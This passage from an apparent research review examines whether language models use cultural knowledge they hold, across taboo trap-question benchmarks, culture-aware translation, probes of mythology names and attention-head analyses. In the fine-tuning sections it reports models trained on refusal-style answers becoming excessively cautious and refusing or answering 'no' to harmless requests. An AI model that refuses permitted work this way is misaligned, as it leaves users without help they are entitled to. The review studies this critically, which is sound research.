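GPT-4o wrote the trap questions. It was instructed to act as a tester and write requests that pressed a model to break or play down a taboo. Its example requests concerned a ban on smoking in public places in Spain. One asked for a story about two people who bond over cigarettes in a busy café, another asked how to get round the ban, and a third asked which cigarettes a tourist would most often see people smoking in the street.

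These requests differ from the green hat case because the person trying to get round the ban already knows about it, a character in a story can break a rule without offending anyone, and the question about cigarettes has a harmless factual answer. A model that complies with such requests may have recalled the rule and had no reason to object. Only an innocent mistake, like the shopper's, tests whether the model mentions a fact the user needs.

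The selection of questions also raised the violation rate. Human reviewers were told to delete any trap question that failed to make a model violate the taboo, so the rates of 67% to 92% are little evidence of how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use. The deletions could also hide a benefit of knowledge, because if models tend to handle a taboo well when they know it, many of those successes would have been removed.

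GPT-4o was then given the taboo and asked to judge the responses. It agreed closely with human annotators (0.85 on the chance-corrected scale). But both followed a rule that counts a harmless response as a violation if it does not identify the problem. A model that steered the shopper towards a grey scarf without mentioning the hat's meaning would fail, even though the scarf would be a good present for the friend. The high agreement shows that GPT-4o applied this rule much as people did, but it is not evidence that the rule is a good one.

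GPT-4o mini's violation rate was 66% in Spanish, 71% in English and 77% in Chinese, but some of this variation could come from the judge, GPT-4o. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six judges score the same responses in English and five other languages. The judges were least consistent across languages on cultural sensitivity, one of the six criteria. They had no reference to work from, so GPT-4o was probably more consistent because its prompt included the taboo.

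### The same problem in a longer request

Newer models also miss sensitivities that they can identify in simpler requests. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, on 200 sensitivities from ten countries, such as the view in Türkiye that throwing bread away is disrespectful. Each request has a short version, in which the user casually mentions a plan that breaks the norm, and longer versions, in which the plan is a minor detail of a larger task.

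On average, the models pointed out the problem in 83.2% of the short requests but only 49.9% of the longer ones, and every model did worse on the longer ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on the longer requests (76%), followed by Claude Opus 4.6 (73%).

Neither version asks for the fact, so this is not a comparison of intrinsic and extrinsic evaluation. In one respect it is better evidence than CulShield's, because mentioning the bread problem unprompted is a more convincing sign of knowledge than answering "no" to a yes-or-no question. Both versions involve the same sensitivities, so the 33-point drop is hard to attribute to missing knowledge.

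The size of this gap is partly due to the test's design. Choi and colleagues chose longer requests in which the problem was easy to miss. They also gave credit only when a model explicitly recognised the sensitivity, so a model that avoided the problem without mentioning it would have failed too.

### Training models to spot the traps

The CulShield team also tried to narrow the gap by fine-tuning. They used GPT-4o to write answers to 658 new trap questions, and each answer contains a refusal, a reason and a suggestion. The one about the green hat is a refusal to help, followed by an explanation of what the hat implies and a suggestion of another colour or a different present.

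Training Qwen3-8B on trap questions alone cut its violation rate in English from 67.5% to 22.0%, but its accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell from 75.6% to 69.0%. The team attributes the fall to excessive caution. Answering "no" too often should raise accuracy on questions like the one about the Chinese man, but it would lower accuracy on questions like the one about Saudi hats. The accuracy figure probably covers both kinds. Qwen3-8B scored 69.9% on the knowledge questions in the main test, and pooling them with the questions about excessive caution gives about 76%, close to the starting figure here.

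The team next added 2,432 questions based on the World Values Survey and 24 yes-or-no questions about taboos. In one survey item, the model plays a chatbot that knows China well and rates, from 1 to 10, how much it agrees that science is unimportant in daily life. The correct output is "2". After training on the full mixture, Qwen3-8B had an accuracy of 78.1% and a violation rate of 23.3%, so it kept nearly all of the improvement on the traps without the loss of accuracy.

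The team concludes that human values and beliefs curbed the excessive caution. That may be so, but the team does not report the over-sensitivity rate after training, and the model may simply have learned the answer format. A program marks the yes-or-no answers by matching text, so a model that has learned to open with an apology could lose points on questions it would otherwise get right. The survey questions gave the model practice at short answers in a fixed format, and the team included the 24 yes-or-no questions for much the same purpose.

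In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) found an effect of this kind when they trained models on World Values Survey answers and had them identify offensive text. The share of unusable responses from an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B fell from 21% to 11%, but models trained on one culture's answers showed no clear advantage on text from that culture. The researchers concluded that the survey data made models better at following instructions without necessarily improving their grasp of cultural values.

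It is also unclear how much the trap training taught models to apply facts they already had. The training answers contain the taboos, and at least one of them, the green hat, is also in the test. The team removed training questions worded too much like test questions, but the same taboo could still appear in both. Still, 658 training questions could cover at most a third of the 2,021 taboos, so memorised facts cannot account for a 44-point fall in violations, and the models must have learned something more general.

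Some of the improvement probably came from a general increase in caution. After training on the mixture, Llama 3.1 8B responded safely in English to 83% of the taboos it recognised, up from 21%, and to 75% of those it did not recognise, up from 19%. Knowledge of the taboos can hardly explain the second increase, though Llama may have encoded some of them and still answered the yes-or-no questions incorrectly. Qwen3-14B failed to recognise about 5% of the taboos in English before training and recognised all of them afterwards. It may have learned some from the training answers, but answering "no" more often would have the same effect.

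A better test would ask the trained models to help choose a green hat for a Saudi friend. Only a model that had learned to avoid green hats in general, rather than to apply the taboo, would refuse. CulShield tests excessive caution only with yes-or-no questions, and a model might answer "yes" to the one about the Saudi man but still refuse to help the shopper.

*AdaCultureSafe* separates behaviour from knowledge more clearly through an experiment with preference training, which rewards a model for favouring the better of two responses. The preferred responses were respectful and used relevant facts, while the rejected ones were offensive, generic or both. Llama 3.1 8B's average respect score rose from 55.6 to 67.6, while its knowledge accuracy barely changed, from 86.6% to 86.8%.

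The training examples covered only Chinese customs, yet respect rose by 12.6 points for China, 14.7 for Japan and South Korea, and at least 9.5 for every other country. Llama may have learned to use what it knows about any culture, or it may just have learned to be more polite. Only the first possibility would strengthen the link between how much a model knows about a custom and how respectfully it responds.

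## Translating culture-specific words

A misto quente is a Brazilian toasted sandwich with ham and cheese. *Multilingual Reasoning Cascades Need More Context* (2026) illustrates a common kind of mistranslation with the English sentence "a hot mix is a sandwich made with bread", where "hot mix" is a literal translation of the sandwich's name.

Translation is an extrinsic test of cultural knowledge in the strict sense. Someone who asks for a translation wants a text they can use, and the model's knowledge of Brazilian sandwiches matters only if it improves that text. Sparck Jones classed translation quality as an intrinsic criterion, but she was evaluating translation systems. Here we are evaluating cultural knowledge, and translation is one of its uses.

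Translation also has an advantage over story writing as a test, because the source text determines which culture-specific items the model has to handle, while a model writing a story can leave out anything it might get wrong. The items to translate are also in the prompt, so the model does not have to infer a country or recall a custom unprompted.

### Sentences from novels

*Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,470 sentence pairs from novels and their published translations. The novels include *The Great Gatsby*, *Don Quixote*, *Anna Karenina* and Yu Hua's *To Live*. The pairs cover 12 translation directions between English, Spanish, Japanese, Russian and Chinese, eight of them into or out of Chinese. These books are famous, so the models had probably seen some of the published translations in training.

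GPT-5 nano scored the models' translations from 1 to 7 on five qualities, using the published translation as a reference. Two concern only the culture-specific items. Contextual accuracy measures whether the translation of the item conveys what the author meant, and cultural adaptation measures whether readers of the other language would understand it without confusion or offence. A score of 4 means adequate, and an established translation gets 7. The other three (fidelity, naturalness and whether the sentence has its intended effect) apply to the whole sentence.

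Averaged over all five, Grok 4.1 did best with 5.18, followed by GPT-4 with 5.14. Google Translate scored 4.50 and Llama 3 8B 3.67. All the models are well behind current flagships. The scores below are averages for each type of item.

| Type of item | Example | Accuracy | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geography and ecology | The Yangtze | 5.03 | 5.30 |
| Organisations and institutions | NASA | 4.88 | 5.05 |
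| Material culture | Cowboy hat | 4.64 | 4.85 |
| Social customs | Thanksgiving | 4.58 | 4.83 |
| Idioms, proverbs and allusions | "No pain, no gain" | 4.39 | 4.73 |

Place names usually have a standard translation, while the meaning of an idiom often can't be worked out from its parts. In one Chinese sentence, the narrator's father calls him buke jiuyao, an idiom for "hopeless" that literally means "beyond the help of medicine". A model translated the sentence as "I was raised without medicine, my mother said".

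A translation can score well on a culture-specific item even when the rest of the sentence is poorly translated. In another example, a narrator far from home gives up hope of escape once he has crossed the Yangtze. The model translated the river's name correctly but wrote that he "lost the courage to run away from home".

The reference translation strongly affects the scores. One model translated li, a Chinese unit of about half a kilometre, as "miles". GPT-5 nano gave the sentence 6 for fidelity without the reference and 3 with it. Another model translated niangjia, a married woman's own parents and siblings, as "her family". Like a bland story, this is not exactly false but loses the distinction that mattered. The reference again lowered the score from 6 to 3.

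Individual scores are still noisy. When GPT-5 nano scored about 1,400 translations again, the rank correlation with its earlier accuracy scores was only 0.64. The correlation between its scores and human scores was 0.45, about the same as between two professional annotators. But this comparison is too favourable to GPT-5 nano, because Yuan and colleagues first removed the translations on which the annotators differed by more than two points. Automatic metrics are not an easy replacement. *From Words to Worlds* (2026) found that existing metrics miss recurring failures with idioms, slang and other culture-specific expressions.

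### Choosing the right meaning and then missing it

One Chinese sentence says that women are all "one xinyan" and that nobody can change what a woman has set her mind on. Xinyan combines the words for heart and eye. In a multiple-choice question about the best translation of xinyan in this sentence, the model correctly chose "stubbornness" over "eyes in one's heart", "inner wisdom" and "mind's eye". But when it translated the sentence, it wrote "Women are all heart-eyed".

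Yuan and colleagues present this as a knowledge-application gap. The translation is certainly bad, but it is less clear what the model knew. The rest of the sentence is about women not changing their minds, and only one of the four options fits that, so a model could choose it without having seen the word before. The sense of stubbornness also comes from the whole phrase, "one xinyan", since xinyan alone means something closer to "heart" or "mind".

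GPT-4o wrote questions like this one about the culture-specific items and used the published translations to decide which option was right. Seven open models then answered the questions. A sentence counted as known if the model correctly answered every question about its items. Yuan and colleagues describe the share of known sentences with poor translations as "non-negligible".

The share of known sentences in the table is an estimate from the published averages. For example, Llama 3 8B's accuracy averaged 4.01 on known sentences, 3.23 on the others and 3.61 overall. The overall average is 49% of the way from 3.23 to 4.01, so about 49% of the sentences must have been known.

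| Model | Known sentences (estimate) | Accuracy: known | Accuracy: not known | Adaptation: known | Adaptation: not known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25% | 4.21 | 3.54 | 4.54 | 3.99 |
| Llama 3 8B | 49% | 4.01 | 3.23 | 4.44 | 3.85 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 61% | 4.37 | 3.74 | 4.64 | 4.26 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 62% | 4.77 | 4.13 | 4.97 | 4.47 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 70% | 4.89 | 4.36 | 5.17 | 4.59 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71% | 5.02 | 4.34 | 5.17 | 4.64 |
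| Qwen2.5 72B | 73% | 5.11 | 4.52 | 5.26 | 4.72 |

In the taboo study, recognising a taboo made hardly any difference to the response. In translation, known sentences scored 0.5 to 0.8 points higher for accuracy, but they could still have been translated much better. If Llama 3.3 70B had translated every sentence as well as the ones it knew, its average accuracy would have risen only from 4.81 to 5.02.

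Some of the difference between the columns probably has little to do with the items. Qwen2.5 72B scored higher on sentences whose items it got wrong in the quiz (4.52) than Llama 3 8B did on sentences whose items it got right (4.01), so general translation skill seems to matter more than the quiz result. That skill also varies by language, with Mixtral scoring 4.81 overall from Spanish into English but 2.90 into Chinese. If Mixtral also answered more quiz questions correctly in the languages it translates best, it would score higher on sentences whose items it got right even if the quiz result made no difference.

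With one four-option question per sentence, lucky guesses would make up about a third of the sentences counted as known for Llama 3 8B and about 12% for Qwen2.5 72B. As with the Igbo questions, the multiple-choice format may also make the models look more knowledgeable than they are.

An earlier study from the same research group, *Aligning Translation-Specific Understanding to General Understanding in Large Language Models* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024), avoided the multiple-choice problem by having the model explain words. GPT-3.5 Turbo first translated 600 difficult sentences between English and Chinese, Estonian or Icelandic, and professional translators marked the words it mistranslated. The model then explained those words, and the translators judged the explanations.

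GPT-3.5 correctly explained 48 of the 179 words and phrases it had mistranslated (27%), with the share ranging from 16% to 32% across translation directions. These were difficult words of all kinds, not just cultural ones, and only one translator judged each direction. Still, the share is far below the equivalent one for English stories in the Indian study, which used quiz questions. The models and tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but requiring an explanation probably accounts for part of the gap.

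### Notes written by the model

To narrow the gap, Yuan and colleagues have the model translate in two stages. It first lists the culture-specific items in the sentence, explains each one and recommends a translation. It then translates the sentence with these notes in the prompt. For the xinyan sentence, a useful note would explain that "one xinyan" describes someone who won't be talked out of things, and suggest "stubborn" or "single-minded".

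The method improved the reported accuracy of all four models tested, but the size of the gain is unclear because the paper compares the method with one-stage scores that are lower than the same models' ordinary scores elsewhere in the paper.

| Model | One-stage accuracy in the comparison | Ordinary accuracy elsewhere | Two-stage accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 3.21 | 3.61 | 4.01 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.81 | 4.13 | 4.53 |
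| Qwen2.5 14B | 4.32 | 4.53 | 5.01 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 4.49 | 4.73 | 5.21 |

The gain is 0.7 to 0.8 points by the paper's own comparison and 0.4 to 0.5 points over the ordinary scores. The comparison may have used a harder subset of sentences, which would explain the lower starting scores. But the columns may instead divide the two-stage translations by quiz result, in which case the overall gain would be between zero and 0.3 points. The column headings, "with knowledge" and "without knowledge", are the same as in the quiz comparison, and Llama's two scores are almost the same as they were there.

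Yuan and colleagues conclude that the gap arises partly because the model fails to activate knowledge it already has. The source of the notes supports this conclusion, because nobody gave the model new facts. Whatever improved the translation was already in the model or the sentence. The same argument applies to the prompt that improved the choice of measurement units.

But the two-stage method also makes the model generate more text before it answers and process the sentence twice, and it singles out the difficult words. Any of these changes could improve the translation even if the explanations add little.

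More computation alone probably does not explain a gain of 0.4 points or more. Letting Qwen3 8B reason before translating raised its accuracy only from 4.46 to 4.61. In the study by Huang and colleagues, GPT-3.5 scored lower when told to translate step by step, but higher when told to explain the difficult words and then revise its draft. In translation into Chinese, about half of this gain disappeared without a filter that removed unhelpful explanations.

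A habit of translating literally does not explain the gap well either. The models' default translations did resemble those they produced when told to stay close to the source, and "heart-eyed" is literal. But when Yuan and colleagues told the models to write naturally for the reader and adapt idioms where necessary, accuracy on the items hardly changed, with differences between −0.11 and +0.04 for the four models in the table.

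A more serious rival explanation is that models may do better simply because they try again. Yuan and colleagues had five stronger models, including GPT-4o and Grok 4.1, retranslate, twice and without notes, the sentences they had scored 3 or less on. Only 42% to 51% of the translations with low accuracy scores stayed at 3 or below both times, though some of this improvement must be noise in the scoring.

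Wu, Aycock and Monz (2025), in *Please Translate Again*, tested this explanation directly on general texts. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash translated from English into eight languages. In one version of the test, the model analysed the text, drafted a translation, refined it and proofread it. In the other, it translated the text and was then asked to translate it again, up to three times. Translating again worked at least as well as the version with analysis. The analysis influenced the wording about as often in translations that got worse as in those that improved.

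This result may not carry over to culture-specific items. Most words in a general text need no explanation, so analysing them adds little, and a better translation of one idiom would barely change the study's automatic scores. Still, the result means that comparing two-stage translation with a single attempt cannot show that the explanations caused the improvement.

A better experiment would give the same model the same sentences under several conditions, each ending in a new translation.

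| Before the final translation, the model... | What a gain over the previous row would suggest |
|---|---|
| translates the sentence and writes notes on its ordinary words | (baseline for a second attempt and extra text) |
| translates it and lists the culture-specific items, with filler notes of the same length | It had not paid enough attention to the items |
| translates it and explains the items | Explaining brings out knowledge that noticing does not |
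| translates it and reads an expert's explanations | It lacked some of the knowledge |

The most important control is the second row, which draws attention to the items without explaining them. If it worked as well as the full method, Yuan and colleagues would still be right that the model had the knowledge, but a list of difficult words would be enough to make the model use it. The last row is also realistic, because Yao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found in *Benchmarking Machine Translation with Cultural Awareness* that language models make better use of external cultural explanations than conventional translation systems do.

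The notes would also be worth grading because they contain the model's explanation of each item. A correct note beside a bad one-stage translation would be much better evidence of a knowledge-application gap than a correct quiz answer.

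## Names of gods, traced inside the model

Ilmarinen is the smith of Finnish mythology, as Hephaestus is of Greek mythology. A model that fails to name him may never have learned who he is, or may have stored his name but be unable to produce it. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* tries to tell these cases apart by examining models' internal activations, and concludes that models represent cultural differences well but lose them when producing an answer. However, the results would look much the same if models were better at recognising a name than recalling it.

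### One role in ten mythologies

The researchers took 27 roles from a standard index of folk literature, such as the smith of the gods, the god of war and the household spirit. They recorded who fills each role in Greek, Roman, Norse, Finnish, Ukrainian, Indian, Egyptian, Chinese, Japanese and Mesopotamian tradition. The smith is Vulcan in Rome, Ptah in Egypt and Lu Ban in China. This makes 270 entries, four of which have no answer, such as the flood survivor in Finnish mythology.

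The 18 open models had between 1.2 billion and 34 billion parameters. Some, such as Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, are recent, but all are much smaller than the current flagship models. The researchers compared three results for each model.

| Test | Input | Success | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | "Ilmarinen embodies the role of" the smith | A classifier reads "Finnish" from the activations | 79% |
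| Selection | The role, the words "Finnish mythology" and ten names | The model picks Ilmarinen | 67% |
| Free recall | The role and the words "Finnish mythology" | The model writes "Ilmarinen" for at least three of five phrasings | 26% |

### Reading the culture from a name

At each layer, a model represents every piece of text as a long list of numbers, its activations. A linear probe uses them to calculate a score for each culture and picks the culture with the highest score:

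$$s_c = w_c \cdot h + b_c$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations for the name, and the probe learns the weights $w_c$ and the constant $b_c$ for each culture $c$. Suppose there were only two activations, (2, 1), with weights of (1, 0) for Finnish and (0, 1) for Greek. If both constants were zero, the scores would be 2 for Finnish and 1 for Greek, so the probe would predict "Finnish". The researchers trained a probe at every layer on four fifths of the entries, tested it on the rest, and reported the best layer.

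A probe can succeed even if the model does not use the information or did little to produce it. Spelling alone often reveals a name's culture, since Ilmarinen, Väinämöinen and Lemminkäinen all look Finnish. A classifier that used only short sequences of letters identified the culture 60% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The average probe scored 19 points higher than this classifier. For the smallest Gemma 4 model, the difference was too small to rule out chance.

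Repeated names inflate both scores. Baldr fills three of the Norse roles, and about one entry in six shares its name with another entry from the same culture. The researchers balanced the cultures when they split the data but apparently did not keep entries with the same name on the same side of the split. A probe could therefore learn that Baldr is Norse from one entry and get credit for the same name in another.

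Word order is a more important limitation. These models process text from left to right, and the name comes before the role in the probe's sentence, so the activations for "Ilmarinen" cannot contain anything about the role. The probe tests whether the model associates the name with Finland, but not whether it knows that Ilmarinen is the smith.

As with the taboos, what looks like knowledge inside a model makes almost no difference to which names it produces. In an average model, the probe identified the culture but the model failed to produce the name for 65% of entries, and both failed for 18%. The model therefore produced 17% of names, fewer than the 26% reported elsewhere, probably because the scoring differed. If the two results were unrelated, we would expect the probe to succeed and the model to fail for about 65% of entries (0.79 × 0.83), which matches the reported share.

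### Choosing a name and recalling it

The probe has ten possible answers, while free recall has no such limit. To allow for this, the researchers gave the models a multiple-choice question listing the ten names that fill the same role in the ten mythologies. Correcting the 67% average for guessing lowers it only to about 63%. Most of the loss remains when the number of options is the same, so they conclude that it happens when the model generates the name.

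But a model can answer this question without having learned the role. Only one of the ten smiths is Finnish, so the model only needs to identify Ilmarinen as a Finnish name. Free recall requires it to have learned which Finnish figure is the smith. A fairer comparison would have the model pick the smith from ten Finnish names. A model that picked Ilmarinen from that list but could not name him unaided would probably have learned that he is the smith.

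As with the Igbo questions, some of these may be unclear without answer options. One role is described as "Hell/Underworld (realm of the dead)". A model that answers "Yomi" for Japan has named the realm correctly, but the answer key has Izanami, who rules it. For "Thunder-god's weapon", the Greek answer is Zeus, not his weapon. Another role, "Transformation: man to bird", barely indicates that the answer should be a name, and the models almost never got it right. If the prompts used these descriptions as published, some of the failures come from unclear questions.

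The table compares the smallest and largest models in five families. It leaves out Llama 3.2 1B, which rarely answered with an option letter.

| Model | Probe | Selection | Free recall | Selection minus recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83% | 60% | 18% | 42 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 74% | 25% | 49 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 61% | 41% | 27% | 14 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 69% | 95% | 43% | 52 |
| Phi-4 mini | 83% | 52% | 20% | 32 |
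| Phi-4 14B | 86% | 86% | 31% | 55 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 75% | 40% | 12% | 28 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80% | 67% | 24% | 43 |
| Yi 1.5 6B | 77% | 42% | 13% | 29 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 83% | 83% | 26% | 57 |

The researchers report that the gap between the probe and free recall shrinks as models grow, but does not close in any family. The gap between selection and free recall widens in all five families, because larger models are much better at recognising names but only somewhat better at producing them.

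The table also shows why the probe is a poor measure of how much a model knows. Gemma 4 31B picked the right name 95% of the time, although the probe identified the culture for only 69% of names. Across all 18 models, free recall correlates with selection at 0.88 but with the probe at −0.17, as calculated from the published scores.

### Missing, hard to recall or suppressed

A model that fails to name Ilmarinen may not have learned that he is the Finnish smith. It may have learned this but fail to retrieve the name from the question, or it may retrieve the name and then rank another name higher. The label for the largest group of failures, "DecodingSuppressed", implies the last explanation, but the scores fit all three.

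The case for suppression would be stronger if a dominant answer, such as Zeus, regularly replaced the right one. When a model got all five phrasings of a question wrong, its five answers began with the same word only 1.1% of the time, so a single fixed substitute is unlikely. A model could still favor Zeus less consistently, because one that answered "Zeus" 40% of the time, independently for each phrasing, would give that answer to all five only 1% of the time. The 1.1% also excludes cases where a model repeated the same wrong answer but did not always begin it with the same word.

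The multiple-choice results give some evidence of such a pull. When models got a Roman role wrong, they chose the Greek figure 49% of the time, compared with 11% expected by chance. But the Greek and Roman lists have the same name for five of the 27 roles, including Apollo as the sun god. Unless the duplicates were removed, some of these errors are cases where the model chose a second copy of the right answer.

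Difficulty with recall can produce a similar pattern without any competing answer. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the fact that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to that point. They then asked about the fact without the passage, in both directions (where Oasis played its first gig, and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk).

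Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning first, they could not reliably recall 26% to 34% of them. Questions that reversed the order of the original text were harder when the models had to produce the answer themselves. GPT-5 recalled 74% of stored facts in reverse and 83% in the original direction. Reversed questions were no harder in multiple choice, where the models could recognise answers that they often could not produce.

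The mythology tests probably involve a similar reversal. A text about Ilmarinen is likely to introduce him by name and then describe him as a smith, but the question gives the role and asks for the name. Calderon and colleagues compare this kind of failure to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. In their tests, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that reasoning-trained models could not recall directly, but at most 20% of facts that were not stored. The mythology researchers turned reasoning off, so their recall scores may be lower than the same models would get in ordinary use.

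The paper's own results contain better evidence of stored names than the probe does. Twelve of the models answered each question in ten English phrasings. On average, the right name appeared at least once for 45% of the entries. Replacing five of the phrasings with ones in a language associated with the mythology, such as Finnish or Italian, raised this to 50%. A model is unlikely to write "Ilmarinen" by chance, so it must have some link between the question and the name even if most phrasings don't elicit it. The scoring was lenient, since a name could appear anywhere in a response of up to 256 tokens. Still, much of the gap seems to arise because recall depends on the wording.

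The effect of language also fits this explanation. Models recalled Greek names 24 percentage points more often in English than in Greek, but they recalled Finnish names 6 points more often in Finnish and Chinese names 7 points more often in Chinese. The remaining names, which models did not produce under any phrasing of the prompt, may be missing from the models altogether.

### When the name appears

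Normally, a model converts only its final activations into words. The logit lens applies this conversion to an earlier layer $\ell$:

$$z_\ell = W\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)$$

$h_\ell$ is the list of activations at that layer, the norm function rescales it, and $W$ turns it into a score for every possible next token. The highest-scoring token is roughly what the model would write if it stopped at that layer. The researchers looked for the layer where the first token of the right name scored highest for at least 5% of the entries. In every model, that layer was in the last 12%. The probe often reached its best score in the first half of the layers, so the researchers conclude that models represent the culture long before they select a name.

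The probe's prompt, however, contained the name, while the prompt for the lens required the model to supply it. The lens can also miss a name that is present in a form the final conversion isn't suited to. If models suppressed names, we would expect right answers to reach the top at one layer and then fall, but the layer where they first reach the top does not show whether they later fall.

Activation patching provides causal evidence that the probe and the lens cannot, because it changes the activations and measures the effect. Suppose a model is asked one question about the Greek smith and another about the Finnish smith. The researchers copy the activations at one layer from the Greek question into the Finnish one, let the model continue, and check whether it now scores "Hephaestus" above "Ilmarinen". In the median model, this switch happened up to 75% of the time, and the most effective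 layer was about 89% of the way through the network. Patching early layers had little effect. Late activations therefore help determine which culture's name the model prefers.

This result doesn't show that a model had the right name and suppressed it. By the final layer, the activations at the end of a prompt contain everything the model will use to choose its next token, so copying them should make it answer the other question on any topic. Six models peaked at this layer. The test also compares only two names, and "Hephaestus" can score higher than "Ilmarinen" even if the model would write neither. Each model had only 20 comparisons (five roles for each of four pairs of cultures), and the figure for Qwen 3.6 27B is an estimate from the logit lens.

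To show that a model knows a name but suppresses it, an intervention would need to make the missing name appear without supplying it. The steering vectors from Veselovsky and colleagues and from Khanuja and colleagues come closer to this, because they made models write local details that the models otherwise left out.

### Attention heads that link an item to a culture

Floro and Benedetto (2026), in *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models*, compared two tasks that do not require the model to recall a name. In one scenario from the first task, a festival must choose between two equally experienced people to speak about feng shui, and the model can answer with the Chinese person, the Caucasian American, or either. The benchmark they used treats the Chinese person as the right answer. In the second task, the model answers a direct question about which identity is most associated with feng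 shui, with "neither" as the third option.

They measured how strongly a model leaned toward the third option in the scenario:

$$S = \log \frac{P(\text{either})}{P(\text{person a}) + P(\text{person b})}$$

They calculated this score with the related identity present, then again with an unrelated one in its place. Suppose a model gives "either" a probability of 80% when neither person has a connection to feng shui, and 50% when one of them is Chinese. The scores are log 4 (about 1.39) and 0, and the difference of 1.39 measures how much the association affects the choice. The same calculation for the direct question gives a knowledge score, so the two tasks use matched items.

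The study tested four older models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 66 cultural items, both before and after instruction tuning. In the tuned models, the association had 3.5 to 5 times as much effect on the direct question as on the scenario. Gemma 2 9B picked the related identity for 89% of direct questions but only 26% of scenarios. For Mistral Nemo 12B, the figures were 93% and 71%.

Floro and Benedetto conclude that models have the knowledge but fail to use it in the decision. Another explanation is that models know that feng shui is Chinese and still judge that ethnicity should not decide between equally experienced speakers. The researchers acknowledge that the benchmark's preferred answer is open to dispute, but that also means choosing "either" may not be a failure to apply knowledge.

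They then looked for the attention heads responsible. An attention head carries information from earlier words to later ones, for example from "feng shui" to "the Chinese person". In each model, they found two or three heads whose attention between these words best distinguished related pairs from unrelated ones. They blocked this attention and measured both effects again. These are the results for the tuned models.

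| Model | Effect on the scenario | Effect on the direct question |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | −23.5% | −26.6% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | −12.3% | −12.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −16.4% | −31.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | −13.2% | −4.8% |

The selected heads clearly matter. Blocking randomly chosen heads in the same layers had almost no effect on the scenarios, and none of 400 attempts matched the drop from blocking the selected heads. Blocking the link from the unrelated person slightly increased the effect of the association. But if the selected heads controlled only the use of knowledge, blocking them would not have affected the direct questions. Only Gemma 2 came close to this pattern. In the untuned models, blocking the heads hurt the direct questions more than the scenarios in all four cases.

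A separate search for heads involved in the direct questions found mostly the same ones. The best candidate for a component specific to use is a single head in Gemma 2. Blocking it along with the other two increased the drop in the scenario from 10.1% to 13.2%, but the drop in the direct question only from 4.5% to 4.8%. Floro and Benedetto describe the two roles as "entangled rather than cleanly modular". They compare knowledge and use more fairly than the mythology study does, because both of their tasks show the model the same item and identities, but they do not find separate mechanisms.

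The selected heads are also only part of the mechanism, since most of the effect remained after blocking them. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (Yamamoto et al., 2026) suppressed particular neurons and reduced scores on cultural benchmarks by up to 30%, with little effect on general language tests.

Strengthening the selected links made the tuned models choose the related person slightly more often, by 1 to 3 percentage points at moderate strengths. In three of the models, accuracy on neutral items such as cryptocurrency trading fell by less than a point. At the higher of these strengths, Llama lost more on the neutral items than it gained on the cultural ones. The researchers suggest that the heads help explain the gap that Veselovsky's team measured between questions with and without a stated country. But both of the researchers' tasks name the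 identities, so they do not test whether a model can infer a culture.

### Overlap between cultures

A competing explanation is that the fault lies in the representation itself. *Entangled in Representations* (Yu, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) introduces CultureScope, a method that uses a model to describe its own activations. In one example, a model names Zakynthos as the most popular holiday destination for Greeks. The researchers insert the activations for this answer into a second prompt for associated words. The model lists Rhodes, Crete and Santorini, but also Turkey and Istanbul. A filter then removes words that have little to do with the original question.

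The researchers measured how distinctive each concept $k$ is for a culture $y$:

$$\chi_{k,y} = \frac{\max(0,\; g_{k,y} - E_{k,y})^2}{E_{k,y}}$$

$g_{k,y}$ is how often the concept appears for that culture, and $E_{k,y}$ is how often it would appear if it had no special connection to any culture. If a concept appears 30 times for China and the expected number is 10, its value is (30 − 10)²/10, or 40. If it is also more common than expected for South Korea, those 40 points count toward the overlap from China to South Korea. A higher total suggests that the model represents more of China's distinctive concepts as Korean too, a problem the researchers call cultural flattening.

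In Llama 3.1 8B, the strongest links were mostly between neighbours, such as from China to South Korea and from Iran to Azerbaijan. Cultures with little text online, such as those of Assam and Ethiopia, had weak links. Yu and colleagues attribute this to a lack of knowledge about these cultures, not to fairer treatment. Their formula would also produce weak links here, because it adds up the overlapping concepts without dividing by the total, so a culture with few concepts usually gets a low score.

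Overlap also doesn't necessarily indicate confusion, because neighbouring countries share many customs. A model could represent Zakynthos accurately and still associate it with Turkey. The effect on answers in multiple-choice tests was small. Llama chose an option from a culture with plenty of online text 19% of the time, compared with an average of 18% for each of the other wrong options.

Adding the decoded concepts to the prompt raised Llama's accuracy on everyday cultural questions from 48.5% to 54.6%, but lowered accuracy from 71.3% to 65.2% on another dataset that required extracting names from a text. The extra information came from the model itself, so the improvement on everyday questions resembles the benefit of having a model write notes before it translates.

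The two accounts may differ mainly because they use different material. Most gods' names belong to one mythology, and their spelling often indicates which one, so a probe can separate them easily. Food, games and holiday destinations overlap between countries, and CultureScope is designed to find overlap. Both problems could exist in the same model, and applying both methods to the same facts would show how often each occurs.

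## Whether knowledge scores are valid and predict good responses

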